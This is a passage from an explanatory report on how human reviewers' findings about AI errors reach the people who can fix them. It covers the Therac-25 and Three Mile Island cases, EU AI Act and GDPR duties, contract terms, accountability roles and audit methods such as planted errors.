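The fault was also present in an older machine, the Therac-20, which shared some of the software. A physicist in Chicago had noticed that fuses blew on his Therac-20 whenever a new class of students used it. After hearing informally about the Tyler accidents, he traced the blown fuses to the same bug. Nobody was hurt, because the older machine had separate protective circuits. He told the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which warned other owners. Two AI products that use the same model could likewise share a fault that has serious results in one and is only a nuisance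 in the other.

Users, regulators and AECL met in March 1987 and agreed on a course of action in a day. The users also wanted a printed record of what the machine had done and access to its source code. AECL refused both, and said there wasn't enough memory for the record. Even so, Leveson and Turner credit the users with finding the problems and forcing the company to respond. Leveson and Turner relied on documents and lawsuits and couldn't see AECL's internal quality control, so they can't establish how much defensiveness and how much poor record-keeping contributed to its denials. FDA investigators thought the company had no mechanism for following up reports of suspected accidents.

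#### Faults that hospitals don't report

American law at the time required manufacturers and importers, but not hospitals, to report dangerous faults. Leveson and Turner cite a government study that found the FDA knew of less than 1% of the deaths, serious injuries and equipment malfunctions in hospitals. Congress extended the duty to hospitals in 1990, so that figure shouldn't be applied to AI products now.

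Under-reporting persists, though. In *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026) say the reporting rate for medical devices is typically low, but give no number. They consider incident reports insufficient for monitoring software that clears X-rays by itself, and suggest that radiologists audit a sample of the scans the software called normal.

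### What the EU's AI Act requires

The AI Act divides the work between the provider (the integrator) and the deployer (the benefits office). Its main duties concern high-risk systems, which include those that assess eligibility for public benefits. The invented insurer's household claims system probably isn't high-risk, since the only insurance uses on the Act's list are risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance. The insurer would have to rely on its contract instead.

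| Article | Who must act | Main duty | Gap in the case of the misread date |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 14, human oversight | Provider | Design the system so that people can understand, override and stop it | The override need not reach anyone else |
| 15, accuracy and robustness | Provider | If the system keeps learning in use, reduce the risk that biased outputs influence its later inputs | It doesn't cover a model that changes only when the supplier releases a new version |
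| 20, corrective action | Provider | Correct, withdraw, disable or recall a system that breaks the Act's requirements, and inform deployers | A rare error may not break any requirement |
| 26, deployers' duties | Deployer | Monitor the system, inform the provider where relevant, and suspend use if it presents a risk | "Where relevant" leaves the office to judge which errors to pass on |
| 72, post-market monitoring | Provider | Collect and analyse data on performance throughout the system's life | The provider need not answer each report |
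| 73, serious incidents | Provider | Report serious incidents to the authorities, investigate and correct them | The reviewer prevented the harm |

Articles 26, 72 and 20 could form most of a feedback loop, in which the office reports the error and the integrator analyses it alongside other errors, then corrects the system and informs every deployer. But the duty in Article 20 begins only when the provider has reason to think that the system doesn't conform. Providers must declare how accurate a system is, and a class of errors can persist for years without pushing the system past its declared error rate. These articles don't require the provider to tell the reviewer what it decided.

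Article 25 requires the integrator and the supplier to have a written agreement on the information, technical access and other help that the integrator needs to comply with the Act. The integrator could use the agreement to demand notice of new model versions, though the article doesn't list this specifically.

#### When the duties start

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, a law that amends the Act, postponed them. The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July, according to the law firm Cooley (2026). The trade association Leaseurope (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in products. The benefits system falls under the earlier date, while AI in a medical device would generally fall under the later one. The recitals of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital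 Omnibus on AI* (2026) attribute the postponement to delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national oversight bodies.

The start date for Articles 72 and 73 is less clear. They were also originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but they are in the Act's chapter on monitoring, not its chapter on high-risk systems. They bind only providers of high-risk systems, so they would probably have little effect before the rules defining those systems apply. It is still safer for a provider to take legal advice before assuming that it has until December 2027.

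### Errors that are too small to report

Article 73 of the EU AI Act gives a provider up to 15 days to report a serious incident after the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of it. The limit is 10 days if somebody has died, and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider can send an incomplete report first. It must investigate the incident, but it must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later study of the causes.

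An incident is serious if it leads to:

- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The misread date led to none of these, because the reviewer corrected it. If she had missed it, the claimant might have gone a month without money, which would be bad but probably not a serious incident. If the system refused hundreds of people, most of them with letters from foreign doctors, the office would have a stronger case for treating the refusals as a breach of their right to equal treatment. A reviewer who sees one misread letter can't know whether hundreds more will follow.

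A high reporting threshold makes serious incidents harder to overlook. If the invented insurer had to report every override, an authority would receive 3,360 reports a year from that office alone and might overlook the one about a death. But ordinary errors below the threshold need another route to the curators, and the Act leaves companies to design most of that route.

For medical devices, Article 73 limits reports to breaches of fundamental rights, since the EU's Medical Device Regulation already covers injuries. That regulation includes incidents that might have led to serious harm, so an error that a radiologist caught in time may count. Manufacturers must also report a statistically significant increase in less serious incidents if it could affect the balance of benefits and risks. This rule suits reviewers' findings better, but a manufacturer can detect an increase in such incidents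 only if hospitals keep reporting them.

The European Commission was supposed to publish guidance on Article 73 by 2 August 2025. It issued a draft on 26 September (European Commission, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). The law firm Latham & Watkins (2025) reported that companies could comment until 7 November and that the Commission planned a final version. No final version seems to have appeared by October 2026, so companies preparing their procedures have only the draft to work from.

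### Repairs that need approval

A supplier that finds the cause quickly may still have to wait to release the repair. In the United States, it generally needs the FDA's permission for a change that could significantly affect a medical device's safety or effectiveness, and retraining a model may qualify. If getting permission takes five months and the fault causes 20 missed errors a month, another 100 patients are affected in that time.

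Therac-25 shows both the benefit of review and the delay it can cause. The FDA declared the machine defective in May 1986. AECL submitted its first repair plan in June, and the fifth and final version in July 1987. During that time, the FDA concluded that the machine needed hardware protection as well as corrected software. Leveson and Turner recount that an FDA reviewer also noticed that AECL's test results appeared to prove the opposite of what the company claimed, because a technician had filled in the form wrongly. If the FDA had approved a plan sooner, every clinic using the machine might have received an inadequate repair.

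The worse mistake was to keep treating patients in the meantime. Clinics used the machine under interim instructions until February 1987, and the second Yakima overdose happened during that period. If a hospital's AI performs badly on images from one scanner, the hospital can stop using the AI for those images the same day, without waiting for a new model to be approved.

The FDA now lets suppliers obtain approval for some changes in advance. Chow and colleagues explain that a supplier with a predetermined change control plan can modify its device after release without a new submission if it follows the protocol the FDA has authorised. The plan describes the intended changes, how the supplier will test them, and their risks. For example, it might allow retraining on images from new scanners if the new version finds at least 90% of the tumours in a fixed test set.

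Planning changes in advance suits faults that the supplier can foresee. A plan for new scanners won't cover a fault in how the software matches scans to patients, and a supplier can't use a plan to give the device a new purpose. Similarly, under the AI Act, changes to a system that keeps learning don't require another assessment if the provider specified them at the first one.

### Reports from outside the supply chain

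The first person to find a fault in a general-purpose model may have no contract with the company that developed it. Longpre and colleagues (2025), in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, propose that AI companies borrow from software security, where researchers have long reported flaws to vendors under published rules. They want a standard report form, disclosure programmes that cover a broad range of flaws, and legal protection for people who test models in good faith. They also propose a coordination centre that would pass each report to every company that may be affected, because a prompt that defeats one model's safeguards often works on others.

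That last proposal would help with the misread date, since none of the 20 offices can see the others' findings. But the analogy with software security is limited, because a vendor can usually confirm a security flaw by repeating the steps, while a model may misread only one date in 1,000. The supplier would need many examples or an estimate of the error rate, and an outsider may have only one case.

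Uptake has been uneven. OpenAI and Anthropic have both paid outsiders for finding ways around their models' safeguards, particularly those meant to prevent help with biological weapons. These programmes rightly reward the discovery of rare and dangerous failures, but a benefits reviewer's finding about dates would be unlikely to qualify. For ordinary errors, she still depends on her office's contract.

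### What to put in the contract

The benefits office could ask the integrator for the terms below. The time limits are suggestions, and a hospital might need much shorter ones.

| Term | What to ask for | What it prevents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Contact | A technical team and a deputy, with a named contact at the model's supplier | Findings that end up with a salesperson |
| Format | An agreed record of the input, output, correction and evidence, with rules for fictional examples and a secure channel for real cases | Reports that omit the date because it might be personal data |
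| Response time | Acknowledgement within two working days and a decision within 20, or within one day if people are coming to harm | Findings that wait indefinitely |
| Version notice | The exact model version with every output, 14 days' notice of a change, and 30 days in which to keep the old version | Errors that nobody can reproduce |
| Disposition | A written disposition for every finding, which the office can pass on to the reviewer | A closed ticket with no explanation |
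| Faults found elsewhere | Notice within five working days of any confirmed fault that could affect the office, including whether anyone came to harm | Another Tyler |

The integrator can't keep some of these promises without the supplier's help. If the supplier can replace the model without warning, the integrator can't give 14 days' notice, so it needs matching terms in its contract with the supplier. It may have to pay for access to a fixed version, which the supplier will eventually withdraw. The office should get enough notice of the withdrawal to run its stored test cases on the replacement.

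Suppliers concerned that notices about other customers would expose confidential information can leave out the customer's name and the details of the case. Without identifying the clinics or patients, AECL could have told Tyler that two other clinics had reported apparent radiation injuries. Suppliers may also worry that a warning will encourage lawsuits, and they may have to compromise on wording. But a notice that omits the injury, as AECL's letter of August 1985 did, doesn't give customers what they need to judge the risk.

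A single benefits office may be too small to insist on any of this. One of the British radiologists in Chow and colleagues' study suggested that regional imaging networks support joint purchasing and create shared test sets. Benefits offices could do the same. Twenty offices that bought together would have more bargaining power, and they could pool their findings on misread dates without waiting for the supplier to connect them.

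## Who answers for a known error, and how to audit the loop

A contract can require an integrator to reply to the benefits office, but someone at each company has to decide what to do about the misread date and explain that decision if the error keeps happening. The invented insurer also needs someone to do this, even though its reviewers and many of its curators work for one employer.

### The argument for holding managers answerable

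The argument has four premises:

1. People who can change a system should answer for its recurring faults.
2. It is fair to ask them to explain only what they knew or should have known.
3. Reviewers' findings supply that knowledge.
4. Without a feedback loop, the blame falls on reviewers, who cannot change the system.

If all four are true, an organisation that relies on human review needs a feedback loop to hold the right people to account. But each premise needs some qualification.

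#### People who can change the system should answer for it

In the opinion article *Human-in-the-Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability*, Clyde (2021) argues that companies make reviewers responsible for decisions without giving them any power. He thinks the executives and technologists who run the system and design the review should answer for it. This is persuasive for recurring faults, because only those executives and technologists can stop them from recurring.

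Several people may share the power to act on a known error. A data scientist might be able to edit the insurer's prompt in five minutes but need a manager's permission to release the change. A manager who refuses should explain why. If the fault lies in a rented model, the insurer can't repair it, but it can stop using the model for some claims and should answer for it if it keeps using the model for them.

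People can be required to explain a fault without being to blame for it. If a manager left a small fault alone for two months while her team repaired a dangerous one, she may have an excellent reason, but she should still have to give it.

Software teams don't agree on who is accountable when one AI agent writes code, another reviews it and an automated system adds it to the product. LeadDev's *AI Code Review Report 2026* put this question to 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe. Of these, 48% chose the person who requested the change and 14% chose the person who approved it (Kerner, 2026, *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*).

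#### They answer for what they knew or should have known

Even if nobody told the claims director about the old policy document, her ignorance may itself be negligent. The insurer's database recorded 180 class A overrides a month, and anyone who read a few dozen of those files would have noticed the pattern. A director who never arranged for anyone to read the files can't use the missing feedback loop as an excuse. The Robodebt Commission similarly criticised two departments for having no system for reviewing tribunal decisions.

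Managers can be responsible whether or not they have a feedback loop, but the loop makes their responsibility easier to establish. An investigator can look up when the director received the finding and read what she decided, instead of having to work out, perhaps years later, what a competent manager would have noticed.

A feedback loop matters more for rare errors. If a fault causes two wrong refusals a month, a competent director could easily miss it in the totals, and she might not be to blame. Once a reviewer has reported it with good evidence, the director can no longer say she couldn't have known.

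Her ignorance doesn't affect what the insurer owes the householder. If the policy covers the leak, the insurer has to pay, no matter who knew about the document.

#### Findings supply the knowledge

Reviewers' findings give the director only part of the knowledge needed, because reviewers don't report errors they miss. They miss half of the class B errors, for example, so the director also needs an audit sample.

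Knowing about a fault also doesn't ensure that anyone acts on it. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, pipe filters had been clogging for weeks before the accident of 28 March 1979, but the managers chose not to shut down the reactor.

#### Reviewers take the blame

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) uses that accident to show how blame can fall on the people nearest to a machine. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the driver. In a moral crumple zone, a human operator with limited control absorbs the blame for a failure, which protects the technological system. This may be intentional, or it may result from how the system works and how journalists report the accident.

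At Three Mile Island, two maintenance workers were trying to clear a clogged pipe at four in the morning when they accidentally cut off the flow of water that carried heat away from the reactor. The reactor shut down automatically, as designed. Then a relief valve opened and jammed, and cooling water drained out. Backup pipes should have replaced it, but somebody had left their valves closed after a test two days earlier, and nothing in the control room showed that they were closed.

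The operators also had no direct reading of the water level and had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and switched off the emergency pumps, and more than a third of the uranium core melted.

Newspapers blamed human error. The presidential commission found problems throughout the plant's management, but still concluded that the accident would have been minor "except for human failures". Elish doesn't deny that the operators made it worse, but she objects that this account leaves out the people who designed the control room, the managers who had ordered workers to cut corners on valve tests, and the regulators who allowed it.

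Elish chose famous accidents to illustrate her idea, so her article can't show how often operators take the blame unfairly. In *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025), Chiodo, Müller and colleagues apply the idea to AI and warn that human review can end up protecting a faulty system from scrutiny. They sort failures of human review into five categories: the machine, the workflow, the interface, the person, and outside pressures such as unreasonable laws. An investigation that considers only the person therefore ignores the other four.

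A reviewer can still deserve some blame. If she had nine minutes for a claim and approved the refusal without opening the file, she should answer for that refusal, but not for the same error recurring in 200 claims a month. A feedback loop doesn't automatically protect her, because an audit sample produces a list of errors with the names of the reviewers who missed them. The insurer has to restrict what managers can do with that list.

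### Green's case against human-oversight policies

Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, goes further than Elish and argues that human review can do harm even before anyone assigns blame. He examined 41 documents on government algorithms, 23 of them proposed or enacted legislation. The policies varied in strictness. The EU's data protection law restricts fully automated decisions, Canada requires a person to make the final decision in high-risk cases, and Washington State requires "meaningful human review" of some uses of facial recognition.

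Green finds two flaws in these policies. First, most research suggests that people can't reliably do what the policies expect of them, such as noticing when an algorithm is wrong. Second, the policies therefore give people a false sense of security. Lawmakers who believe a reviewer will catch the errors may allow an algorithm they would otherwise reject, and vendors and agencies can shift the blame for harm onto junior staff.

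He proposes a two-stage process he calls institutional oversight, rather than an end to human review or a ban on algorithms. An agency must first justify in writing why an algorithm suits the decision at all, with evidence that the proposed human review works. It must then publish the justification for public review and get the responsible body's approval before using the algorithm.

Defenders of human review reply that an unreliable safeguard can still be worth having. The most experienced radiologists in the mammography experiment still got 46% of scans right when the AI was wrong. That is poor for a final safeguard, but useful if nobody mistakes it for complete protection. Chiodo and colleagues, citing legal scholars, accept that even a person who can only stop a machine has a crucial safety role.

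Ghanem's article on AI in software security, *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), offers a more qualified defence. He accepts that people rely too much on machines, but argues that an organisation can reduce the problem by having reviewers make their own judgement first, giving them enough time, and testing them with planted errors. He also argues that, under present laws and standards, machines can't take over three human jobs: deciding what the system is for, answering for what it does, and stopping it. None of these requires a person to approve every output. He reports no new experiment and presents his main claims as hypotheses for others to test.

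Green defines human oversight as people judging single outputs at the moment the algorithm produces them, and his evidence concerns only that. It doesn't show that people are equally bad at studying 180 overrides and finding an old document. A feedback loop could supply the evidence he wants from agencies, since an audit sample measures how many errors reviewers miss. But the second flaw he identifies applies to loops too, because an agency could answer complaints by pointing to its findings database without ever repairing anything.

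### What the rules require

#### GDPR Article 22

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, gives people a "right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly agreed to it. If an organisation relies on the contract or consent exception, the person can still demand human intervention, give their view, and contest the decision.

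If the insurer checked only 10% of claims, a householder might be able to use these rights to get an automatic refusal overturned. If it checks every claim, Article 22 probably doesn't apply, because a person makes the final decision. European data protection authorities say that a review counts only if it is meaningful and the reviewer has the authority to change the result.

Article 22 doesn't require anyone to find out why the system was wrong, replace the old document, or look for other householders who received the same refusal. One of the GDPR's recitals calls for measures to correct the factors that make personal data inaccurate and to minimise the risk of errors in profiling, but recitals guide interpretation and don't create duties. Clyde fears that companies will set up review departments to satisfy Article 22 and so create a culture "where harms are mitigated, but never halted".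 Chiodo and colleagues call Article 22's approach to human review simplistic, because it doesn't distinguish between a person who can only stop a decision and one who works on it with the machine throughout.

#### ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST framework

Two voluntary documents cover repairs in more detail. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023, describes how an organisation should manage its AI systems, and outside auditors can certify compliance. To comply, the organisation must assign responsibilities, assess risks, monitor performance and carry out internal audits. When it discovers a "nonconformity", it must deal with the consequences, look for the cause and for similar cases, decide whether to remove the cause, check that any action worked, and keep records.

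This covers much of a feedback loop, but it applies only to nonconformities, which are failures to meet a requirement. If the insurer requires only that 95% of proposals be correct, its system meets the requirement at 96%, and the 200 wrongful refusals a month caused by one old document may not count as a nonconformity. The insurer could close this gap by also requiring, for example, that every confirmed error class have a disposition within 20 working days.

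The *AI Risk Management Framework*, which the US standards agency NIST also published in 2023, refers to feedback more directly. It asks organisations to regularly build "adjudicated feedback" into the design of their systems, which means feedback that somebody has assessed. It also asks them to do the following:

- document who is responsible for what
- let users report problems and appeal against outcomes
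- decide who can switch a system off
- document the risks that remain
- tell affected people about incidents and errors

An organisation that did all this would have most of a feedback loop. But nobody certifies or enforces compliance with the framework, and the framework sets no deadline for answering a finding.

### Four roles

To meet these expectations, an organisation needs people in at least four roles. Ghanem similarly distinguishes between operators who handle single actions, supervisors who monitor the system, and an accountable owner who sets policy and accepts any remaining risk.

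| Role | In the claims office | Powers and duties |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Receives findings | A coordinator in the quality team | Acknowledges each finding within two working days, asks for missing evidence, and passes it on |
| Decides | The head of claims automation | Gives every finding a disposition, and explains overdue ones to the claims director each month |
| Can stop the system | The duty manager for claims | Can suspend all or part of the system at once, without the owner's permission |
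| Hears appeals | The insurer's risk committee | Can order a new decision if the owner misses the deadline or rejects a finding without good reason |

The duty manager needs the power to stop the system because the owner may be reluctant to suspend her own project. Restarting it should require a written decision from the owner. The insurer should practise stopping it too, since an untested procedure may fail when someone needs it.

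A reviewer must be able to appeal without going through the owner or her own manager. In a small company, one person can receive findings and decide on them, but someone else should hear the appeal. Ghanem wants the accountable owner to be independent of the team that builds or runs the models. That would be difficult at the insurer, where the person who knows enough to decide probably manages that team, so an independent appeal is a reasonable substitute.

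Work tends to be delayed when no one owns it. ETN's *Tekoäly kirjoittaa koodia nopeammin kuin ihminen ehtii tarkastaa*, a Finnish article, reports 2026 figures from LinearB, which sells software for measuring developers' productivity. Across 253 organisations, code changes by AI agents waited more than five times as long for review as other changes. The article names the lack of a clear owner as a central problem, although the figures don't show how much of the delay this lack causes.

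### Accepting a known risk

The owner doesn't have to repair every fault. Suppose a new version of the claims system misreads some handwritten invoices and proposes payments that are too small. The owner decides to leave the fault in place for a few months and records that decision.

| Part of the record | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Extent | Reviewers correct about 9 errors a month. An audit of 2,000 accepted outputs found one more, which suggests about 5 missed a month, though the true number could be anywhere from 1 to 27. |
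| Harm | Underpayments of €10 to €120 so far |
| Decision | Accept the risk until 30 June |
| Reason | The supplier's June version reads handwriting better in trials. Until then, typing in all 300 handwritten amounts would take 15 hours a month and delay other payments. |
| Limit | A second person checks every handwritten invoice over €1,000. |
| Compensation | In July, the new version rereads all stored handwritten invoices. Staff check any that differ, and the insurer pays what it owes with interest. |
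| Reasons to end it early | One underpayment over €200, or more than 20 corrections in a month |
| Disagreement | Two reviewers wanted staff to type in the amounts immediately. |
| Owner | Head of claims automation, 2 April. The risk committee received a copy on 9 April. |

The owner can defend this decision because she has stated what she doesn't know, limited the largest losses, and arranged to repay everyone. Repayment is especially important because householders bear the risk while the insurer saves the 15 hours. If the entry read only "Low impact, accepted", the risk committee would have nothing to assess.

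The date matters as well, because a temporary exception with no date can last for years without anyone deciding that it should. If the June version is late, the owner has to make the case again, and the committee should ask harder questions the second time.

She doesn't have the authority to accept every risk. If most handwritten invoices come from older householders, the fault may be unlawful discrimination, and she needs legal advice before leaving it in place even for a month.

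### The fear of creating evidence

An insurer's lawyers may reasonably worry about these records. If a householder sues, the insurer may have to hand over the findings, which would prove it knew about the fault. A finding left unanswered for a year could look worse in court than no finding at all, so an insurer that collects findings without the staff to deal with them may increase its legal risk.

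An insurer that keeps no findings still has the evidence, however, because its claims database contains the overrides. An expert witness could group them just as a curator would, and the court might then ask why the insurer never did. A dated disposition with sensible reasons at least gives the insurer a defence. American federal courts generally don't admit a later repair as proof of negligence, although they may admit it for other purposes.

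In 2014 General Motors recalled millions of cars with an ignition switch that could cut the engine while someone was driving. An investigation that GM commissioned found that some employees had taken no notes at important safety meetings because they believed the company's lawyers didn't want them to. The lack of notes didn't protect GM from lawsuits or penalties, and it made it harder to work out who had known what.

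The insurer can reduce the risk by having reviewers record what they saw, without opinions about who broke the law. Lawyers can give their advice in separate documents. Sending every finding through the legal department to keep it confidential would be a mistake, because curators need the facts to repair the system, and legal privilege usually protects the advice but not the facts behind it. The rules differ between countries, so the insurer should settle these arrangements with a local lawyer before the first dispute.

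### An audit in four parts

Somebody outside the curating team should check once a year whether the feedback loop works. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, use the term "organizational integrity" for an institution's ability to audit and override its systems, assign responsibility, and learn from incidents. They warn that an organisation can formally keep human review while losing the ability to do any of this. The audit below tests for this loss.

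#### Trace 20 findings forward

The auditor picks 20 overrides, each at least three months old, at random from the claims database. Picking from the curators' list would exclude every finding that never reached them. For each override, the auditor looks for a usable finding, a group, a diagnosis, a disposition with an owner, any change that followed, and a reply to the reviewer.

A sample of 20 findings is enough to expose a bad loop. If a quarter of findings get lost, the chance that all 20 arrived is only 0.3%. But if 5% get lost, the auditor will see no losses 36% of the time. Even if all 20 arrived, the auditor can conclude only that the true loss rate is probably below 14%.

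#### Trace five changes back

The auditor then picks five recent changes to the prompts, documents, rules or thresholds and asks what led to each one. A new law or a supplier's update is a good answer. If a curator says a reviewer mentioned the problem over lunch, the repair may be sound, but the information isn't reaching curators through the official route. The auditor should also check that the original failures are in the regression test and that the other reviewers who reported the problem know about the repair.

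#### Plant known errors

Next, the auditor adds 40 fictional claims with wrong proposals to the reviewers' normal work. The claims must not trigger real payments. Reviewers should know that the insurer does this, but not when, and their managers shouldn't see individual results. Afterwards, somebody has to remove the fictional claims from the training data and the monthly figures.

If reviewers catch 28 of the 40 fictional errors, the catch rate is 70%, with a 95% interval from 55% to 82%. The auditor can also track whether those 28 reach the curators, who don't know the errors are fictional. A few false findings, which report correct outputs as wrong, will show whether the curators check what they receive.

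Planted errors can give too favourable a picture if they are easier to notice than the system's own. Ghanem uses a formula that shows why. Let b be the chance that a system gets a particular case wrong, and t the chance that a reviewer would miss the error. If the two fail independently on any given case, the share of all cases in which an error gets through is:

average of b × average of t + covariance of b and t

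The covariance is positive if the cases that are hard for the system also tend to be hard for the reviewer. Suppose that half of an office's files are simple. The system gets 2% of them wrong, and reviewers would miss 10% of those errors. The other half have long attachments. The system gets 6% of them wrong, and reviewers would miss half of those errors. Overall, errors get through in 1.6% of decisions, or 160 out of 10,000. Multiplying the average error rate (4%) by the average miss rate (30%) gives only 1.2%, or 120 out of 10,000, because it doesn't account for reviewers doing worst where the system makes most of its mistakes.

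The auditor should therefore plant errors like those in past findings and audit samples, including some hidden in attachments. Ghanem suggests dividing the share of the system's own errors that reviewers miss by the share of independently planted errors they miss. If they miss 30% of the system's errors and 15% of the planted ones, the ratio is 2, and the planted errors are probably too easy or of the wrong kind.

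#### Interview reviewers

Finally, the auditor interviews about eight reviewers separately and in confidence. Questions about attitudes aren't much use, because a reviewer who says that she is sceptical of the system may still accept most of what it proposes. @IT's *AIコーディングが日常化、だが「コードを信頼できない」「検証もやり切れない」* (2026) describes a survey of more than 1,100 developers by Sonar, which sells software for checking code. Of those developers, 96% didn't fully trust AI-written code to work correctly, but only 48% always checked it before adding it to a project.

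It is better to ask about particular events:

- What was the last error you reported, and what happened to it?
- When did you last have a doubt about an output and leave it unchanged?
- What would your manager say if you overrode twice as many outputs next month?
- Which error do you see so often that you no longer report it?

The last question may reveal a class of errors that is missing from the records. The auditor can then compare the answers with the 20 findings. If the database shows a reply to every finding but six of the eight reviewers have never seen one, the replies may be going to an inbox that nobody reads.

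### What to measure between audits

Four measures can show how well the feedback loop is working from month to month, but a team under pressure could improve any of them without improving the system.

| Measure | Definition | How to game it | How to check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Time to disposition | Median working days from the reviewer's report to the recorded decision | Reject findings quickly, or leave difficult ones open | Publish the number and age of open findings, and have somebody else recheck a sample of rejections |
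| Recurrence | Confirmed errors in a repaired class per 1,000 relevant cases, over the 90 days after the repair | Call a returning error a new class | Have somebody outside the team group the findings |
| Share of findings answered | Percentage of findings for which the reviewer received a decision with a reason within 30 days | Send everyone the same vague message | Ask reviewers what the reply told them |
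| Missed errors | Errors per 1,000 accepted outputs in a random audit sample | Choose easy files or lenient auditors | Let software choose the files, and plant some known errors among them |

Suppose the curators receive 20 findings, reject 12 of them the next day without reading them, and leave the other eight open for three months. The median time to disposition, which excludes open findings, is one day. A manager who saw only that figure might think the curators were handling findings well.

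Few software teams seem to measure what gets past their reviewers. In the LeadDev survey, 22% of respondents said their organisations track defects that reach the finished product, the survey's closest equivalent to errors that reviewers miss. Another measure, how much text their AI tools process, is tracked by 30% but mainly reflects cost, and 24% track no review metrics at all. Only 14% have clear standards for reviewing AI-written code that they apply consistently. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey and benefits if these figures look bad. The low figures fit poorly with the 82% of respondents who say developers still check most or all AI-written code by hand. Many organisations are evidently paying for human review without finding out how well it works.

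Even fewer teams may be prepared for AI errors. Only 13% of software teams have a plan for responding to them, according to *81% of Software Teams Have Merged AI-Written Code They Didn't Fully Understand* (2026), a press release from TestMu AI about its own survey. TestMu AI sells testing tools, so it also has an interest in the result. We can't infer much about hospitals or insurers from either survey. Even a team that counts its defects may correct the code each time without changing the AI tool's instructions.

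### When overrides fall

The override rate isn't one of the four measures because it can fall for opposite reasons. If the insurer's reviewers override 200 proposals this month instead of 280, the model may have improved, or the reviewers may have stopped looking so closely.

| | Before | Better model | Less attentive reviewers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong proposals | 400 | 286 | 400 |
| Overrides | 280 | 200 | 200 |
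| Missed errors | 120 | 86 | 200 |
| Catch rate | 70% | 70% | 50% |
| Likely errors in an audit of 2,000 accepted outputs | 25 | 18 | 41 |
| Likely catches out of 100 planted errors | 70 | 70 | 50 |

The override log looks the same in the last two columns, but the results for the audit sample and the planted errors differ. A drop from 25 to 18 errors in the sample could easily be due to chance, so it wouldn't prove that the model had improved. A result near 41 would be much harder to attribute to chance, especially if reviewers had also caught fewer planted errors.

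The claims may also have become easier, perhaps because a dry summer brought fewer leaks. To check, curators can run the old version of the system on this month's claims. If it makes fewer mistakes than it used to, the claims have become easier, and the new version accounts for less of the improvement.

If the catch rate has fallen, the insurer still has to find out why. Reviewers may be tired, have too many files, or have a manager who dislikes overrides, and planted errors can't show which. The interviews might, if reviewers trust the auditor to keep their answers confidential.
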